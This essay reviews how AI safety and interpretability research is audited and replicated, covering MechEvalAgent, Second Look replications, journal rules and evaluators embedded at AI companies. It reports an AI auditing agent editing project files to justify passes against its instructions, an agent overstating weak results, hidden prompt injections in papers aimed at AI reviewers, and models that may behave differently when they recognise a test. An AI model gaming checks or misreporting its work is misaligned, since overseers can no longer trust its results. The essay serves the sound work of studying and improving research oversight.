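Disclosure rules help only if someone checks what authors disclose. For many interpretability papers, an auditor can start by rerunning the code, since the network and data are often free to download. *The Story is Not the Science*, by Xiaoyan Bai and four colleagues, describes a system called MechEvalAgent that automates this, and tests it on 30 projects. The system found at least one reproducibility failure in 28 of them, but many of these failures were due to broken software rather than misleading claims.

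### How MechEvalAgent checks a project

MechEvalAgent works from a project's report, plan, data, code and guide to the code. Human researchers rarely publish a plan, so for human projects Bai and colleagues took the goals and methods from the paper. Several AI agents running on the coding tool Claude Code then apply 23 yes-or-no checks.

| Part | Checks | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 9 | Compare the claims with the results, and the planned method with the code |
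| Reproducibility | 11 | Run the code, repeat the experiments and compare the results |
| Generalisability | 3 | Try the finding on a new model or new data, and the method on a related task |

The agent that repeats the experiments can't see the original report, so it can't copy the numbers. Another agent compares the old and new results. The whole evaluation runs three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time. Suppose a single run misses a real fault 30% of the time and wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, requiring three passes cuts the rate of missed faults to 2.7% but raises the rate of false alarms to 14%.

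AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects. In ten they tried to replicate a known result, and in ten they explored an open question, such as which circuit in a model detects sarcasm. People had written the remaining ten projects. One human expert ran the same checks on each project, including the reruns, and took 2.2 hours per project on average. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one.

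### What it found and what the experts missed

The experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and raised 51 other issues. If all 51 are real, the experts caught 67 of the 118 failures that MechEvalAgent found, or 57%. If they also caught 57% of all failures, there were about 153 in total, including about 15 that neither the experts nor MechEvalAgent found. The number missed is probably higher, because failures that are hard for a person to spot may also be hard for an AI agent.

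Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the system, one that could read only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it. The table gives the share of checks on which each version agreed with the experts.

| Version | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |
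| Code, but no running | Not applicable | 57.2% | 20.0% |

The report alone was nearly enough to judge whether a project's argument was coherent. On the other checks, agreement often fell well below the 50% expected from random guessing, because the restricted versions tended to mark an item as failed when they had no evidence that it should pass. A human reviewer with the same evidence could write "I can't tell", which a yes-or-no check doesn't allow. The drop therefore shows that the system needs to run code, but it probably exaggerates how badly a careful human would do with the paper alone.

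In one project, an AI agent searched for the circuit that a model uses to complete acronyms, and reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of the circuit's quality. When MechEvalAgent reran the analysis, it got 0.72 in all three evaluations. The numbers differed because a line of code kept only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. The human expert had noticed nothing wrong. This selection made the circuit look slightly worse, but a similar line could keep 20 examples that make a circuit look better. Someone could also have found the line by reading the code, but nobody had a reason to look for it until the two numbers differed.

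Some other failures did involve misleading claims. In a project on indirect object identification, an agent wrote that its results strongly supported its hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong name on average. In another project, disabling the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components.

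MechEvalAgent missed the case closest to cherry-picking. An agent reported that a neuron's contribution to multilingual tasks was +0.13, but a human expert found that this number came from the translation task alone, not the average over all tasks.

### How much the audit proves

The figure of 28 projects in 30 is less alarming than it sounds, because a project counted if it failed even one of the 11 reproducibility checks. If each check failed independently one time in five, 91% of projects would fail at least one. Many failures came from missing packages, array shape errors, or models that wouldn't load, and one check penalised needlessly repetitive code. Checks on code quality and execution failed 60% of the time, compared with 13% for checks on the replication itself, including whether its results matched the original.

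The experts were three of the paper's own authors, who also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5. Independent raters might have been less generous. Only one expert judged each project, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed. The agreement rate of over 80% is also hard to interpret where most items pass. If experts fail 10% of items, a system that approves everything will agree with them 90% of the time. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of 87 failures (77%), which is a more informative result.

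In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access and tracked every change, but it still occasionally altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. Authors may also try to influence an AI reviewer, and some have already hidden instructions in their papers to raise their scores.

A rerun would reproduce the invented deadline figure perfectly but wouldn't reveal the 299 other features that the team read. The generalisability checks are more likely to expose the problem, since an agent that tried the feature on recipes might find it active on cooking times. But only three of the 30 projects failed these checks, which may have been too easy to pass. Sometimes the system checked only whether early layers had roughly the same function in another model, and the experts considered that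 too weak a test.

### Second Look Research and the dispute over failed replications

People are also replicating AI safety papers by hand. Second Look Research ran a fellowship for this in the summer of 2026. *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab* lists it as one of two programmes that summer at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory.

Stevinson and colleagues had argued that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, makes networks easier to fool with small changes to their input. Second Look rebuilt their experiments on small artificial networks and confirmed all three main claims, but some of the numbers changed a lot. The table gives the percentage of inputs that a network with five internal dimensions still classified correctly under attack.

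| Features per dimension | Original paper | Authors' released code | Second Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 87.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 59.0 | 66.4 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 33.5 | 36.7 | 30.1 |

With two or more features per dimension, Second Look's attack was more successful. The original paper described an attack that starts from several random positions, but the released code omitted this, and Second Look restored it. An auditor who only ran the released code would have found that the numbers didn't match, but would have repeated the weaker attack. This is a good reason to rewrite some experiments from the paper's description, even though it takes much longer than a rerun. The main conclusion still held, since networks with more features per dimension were easier to fool in all three columns, apart from a small reversal in the released code's first two rows.

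The fellows found that some codebases were incomplete, had settings that differed from the paper, or were not public at all. Second Look now plans to rerun selected experiments whenever a major new model appears, spending up to about $5,000 per paper. It will post the results even when nothing has changed, because unsurprising replications are easy to leave unpublished. However, some older experiments may no longer work on new models. A model trained on descriptions of a famous safety test may recognise the scenario and behave differently.

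Nobody has a good estimate of how often safety papers fail to replicate. Before the fellowship, an early-career researcher who later helped run Second Look complained online that several well-received papers were hard to replicate, and that one was mostly false and looked good only because of a very particular evaluation. The researcher declined to name it, and one critic replied that readers could not assess the complaint without examples. A more experienced researcher agreed that many safety papers do not replicate well, but said that many replicate partly and that whether this is a problem depends on what the paper claimed.

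Auditors also risk blaming a paper for a replicator's mistake. Some real results depend on practical knowledge that the authors never wrote down, so a newcomer can fail to reproduce them. But if an effect appears only with one seed or one way of counting successes, the authors should have made a narrower claim. The published replications can't show how common either problem is, because Second Look chose which papers to test. MechEvalAgent's results can't either, because AI agents wrote two-thirds of its sample.

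### The Alignment Journal's rules

The new Alignment Journal could give replications a formal outlet. It launched with eight senior editors, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI, and Daniel Murfet, who studies how networks develop during training. It began with invited papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

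The journal welcomes negative results, including refutations of published work, but it rejects without review any interpretability paper that reports findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. It would reject the deadline figure for that reason. It would probably also reject a replication showing that feature 4,112 disappears when the team retrains its autoencoder, because it seeks claims that would still matter if the particular model or dataset were forgotten. A general result about when features recur would have a better chance.

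The journal strongly encourages authors to release their data and code but does not require it, and it tells reviewers to consider how easily others could reproduce the work. Each accepted paper will appear with a second abstract by a reviewer, which should warn readers if code or data are missing. Such a warning takes the journal little effort and would be hard for readers to overlook. But authors who can't accept the reviewer's wording may withdraw the paper, and then the journal publishes neither the paper nor the reviewer's abstract.

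The Alignment Journal tentatively plans to pay reviewers about $500 to $2,000 per paper. One draft scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds bonuses for speed and for writing the abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The scale includes no specific payment for running code, although an editor could count a rerun towards an excellent review. Since Bai's experts often needed more than three hours for a human-written project, it would be sensible to add a separate bonus for reruns.

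The Alignment Journal's automation plans also focus on reading. The journal wants software that flags mistakes an editor can quickly verify, and it plans to show reviewers an AI-written report only after they submit their own, so that the report doesn't influence them. It considered a published proposal that included using coding agents to check reviewers' claims against a paper's code, but judged that such tools would bring modest benefits and take a lot of work to build well. MechEvalAgent's results suggest that the benefits could be larger for interpretability papers, at least for reproducibility.

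### Results from models that outsiders can't open

None of this works directly for research on closed models such as Claude. One alternative is to repeat the experiment on an open model. In 2026 Anthropic published a method called the J-lens, which estimates the words that a model's intermediate activations would make it more likely to say. An older method, the logit lens, treats an intermediate activation h as though it came from the last layer. The J-lens first multiplies it by a matrix J, the average effect of a small change in h on the final layers:

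logit lens: W · norm(h)

J-lens: W · norm(J h)

Here norm rescales the activations and W converts them into a score for every word.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the older logit lens did better than the J-lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is good evidence that the J-lens does not improve on the logit lens in every model, but weak evidence about Claude, which is far larger and may organise its activations differently.

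Anthropic also asked outsiders to comment on its report before publication. The commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* says that Anthropic was still revising the report while the commentators wrote, partly in response to their questions. Neel Nanda, another commentator, had some of the experiments repeated on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. One experiment used the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", which requires the unstated step "France". In Claude's middle layers, replacing the hidden country changed the answer more effectively than replacing the answer itself, which suggests a real intermediate step. On some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, the two replacements worked about equally well, as they might if the model represented only a vague idea of Frenchness. A figure showing only the champagne prompt would not have revealed this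 variation. Nanda still found the overall evidence for intermediate steps convincing.

A failure to replicate a result on another model is ambiguous. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* looked for Claude's reported ability to notice and describe some of its own internal states, which Anthropic had described, and did not find it in Llama. Its author suspects that Anthropic's training gives Claude the ability. That may be right, but an error in the original experiment could also explain the different results, and only someone with access to Claude can determine which explanation is correct.

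Outsiders can at least test what a closed model writes. Anthropic had stated in reports on new models that the models no longer relied much on hints slipped into test questions, which would make an older test of honest reasoning uninformative. Redwood Research checked this claim in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, after an Anthropic employee pointed out that it was mistaken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still followed one type of wrong hint, a mark beside an answer, on 24% of the eligible questions. But Redwood could not reproduce the numbers that the older test's original paper reported for DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download. Part of the difference may come from the AI judge, because the original paper did not include the judge's exact instructions. For the newest closed models, Redwood could see only a summary of the reasoning.

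Some work may never reach outsiders in any form. *On closed-door AI safety research* discusses accounts of AI companies keeping safety research to themselves, and participants point out that some of this research could also help build more capable systems.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Auditors who work inside a company could avoid most of these obstacles. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability.

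Their publication rights differ:

| Company | What the evaluators may publish | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (METR staff) | Their own reports | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| OpenAI (all four assessors) | Independent findings on work within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

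METR's staff at Anthropic seem best placed to find unreported runs. An employee can often open a colleague's experiment folder, see that an autoencoder was trained with ten seeds when the paper reports only one, and ask about the rest. Whether METR can do the same depends on how much access it has in practice and whether the researchers kept the files. At OpenAI, an assessor could inspect abandoned interpretability runs only if the agreed scope included them. Goodfire has the right expertise, but its scope would also have to include those runs.

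For a figure like the deadline example, the most useful finding would be easy to publish. "The team read 300 features and judged 24 clear" reveals almost nothing about how a model works, so a company would have little reason to call it confidential, though it might have reason to withhold the full list of features. Under either arrangement, if a company did redact the count, at least one outsider would still know it.

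Six evaluators can't audit every figure a large company produces, but they could choose a few published figures at random and ask for the complete record behind each. If researchers don't know which figures the evaluators will pick, they have a reason to keep good records for all of them.

### Cheap reruns and complete logs

AI agents make it easier to check a result, but also to search for a flattering one. If an analysis takes an agent half an hour, the agent can run 48 versions in a day, and the team can report only the best. Whole journals may soon consist of work by agents. One example is *Mirror*, a journal of interpretability research that language models conduct and write.

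Researchers can guard against cherry-picking by testing the best-performing method on benchmarks or models that weren't used to select it. Anthropic used AI agents to develop methods for correcting ten kinds of misaligned behaviour, then tried the strongest methods on a separate benchmark and on larger models. The methods still worked, which would be unlikely if they had done well on the original tests only by chance.

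Agents also tend to leave better records than people do. The software that Bai's research agents used stores their code and its output in notebooks as they work, and the projects included the human instructions and the agents' plans. MechEvalAgent compared the plans with the code and found a mismatch in 23% of projects. If an agent had found feature 4,112, an auditor could use a record like this to count how many features it had opened first, rather than rely on anyone's memory.

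A log doesn't guarantee an accurate report. In the project on indirect object identification, the code's output included the −4.2%, but the report called the evidence strong. Automated research can also still need a lot of human checking. In Redwood's work on hints, an automated system ran nearly all the experiments, but a person still spent about 28 hours on the project, mostly on the write-up, which included correcting mistakes and verifying results. The system had left out one of the two sets of test questions and written grading instructions that favoured one answer.

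The log also has to be complete. A researcher can start an agent 20 times, keep the best session and delete the rest, and the surviving log will look spotless. One way to prevent this is to link the records. A hash function H turns any file into a short code that changes if the file changes, so each run's code can include the one before it:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, record of run n)

If the team sends each new code to an outsider as the work proceeds, it can't later remove run 7 without breaking the chain from that point on. It could still run its search on another computer that keeps no log. Inside a company, though, evaluators could compare the log with records of which machines the team used and ask about any hours of unexplained computing time.
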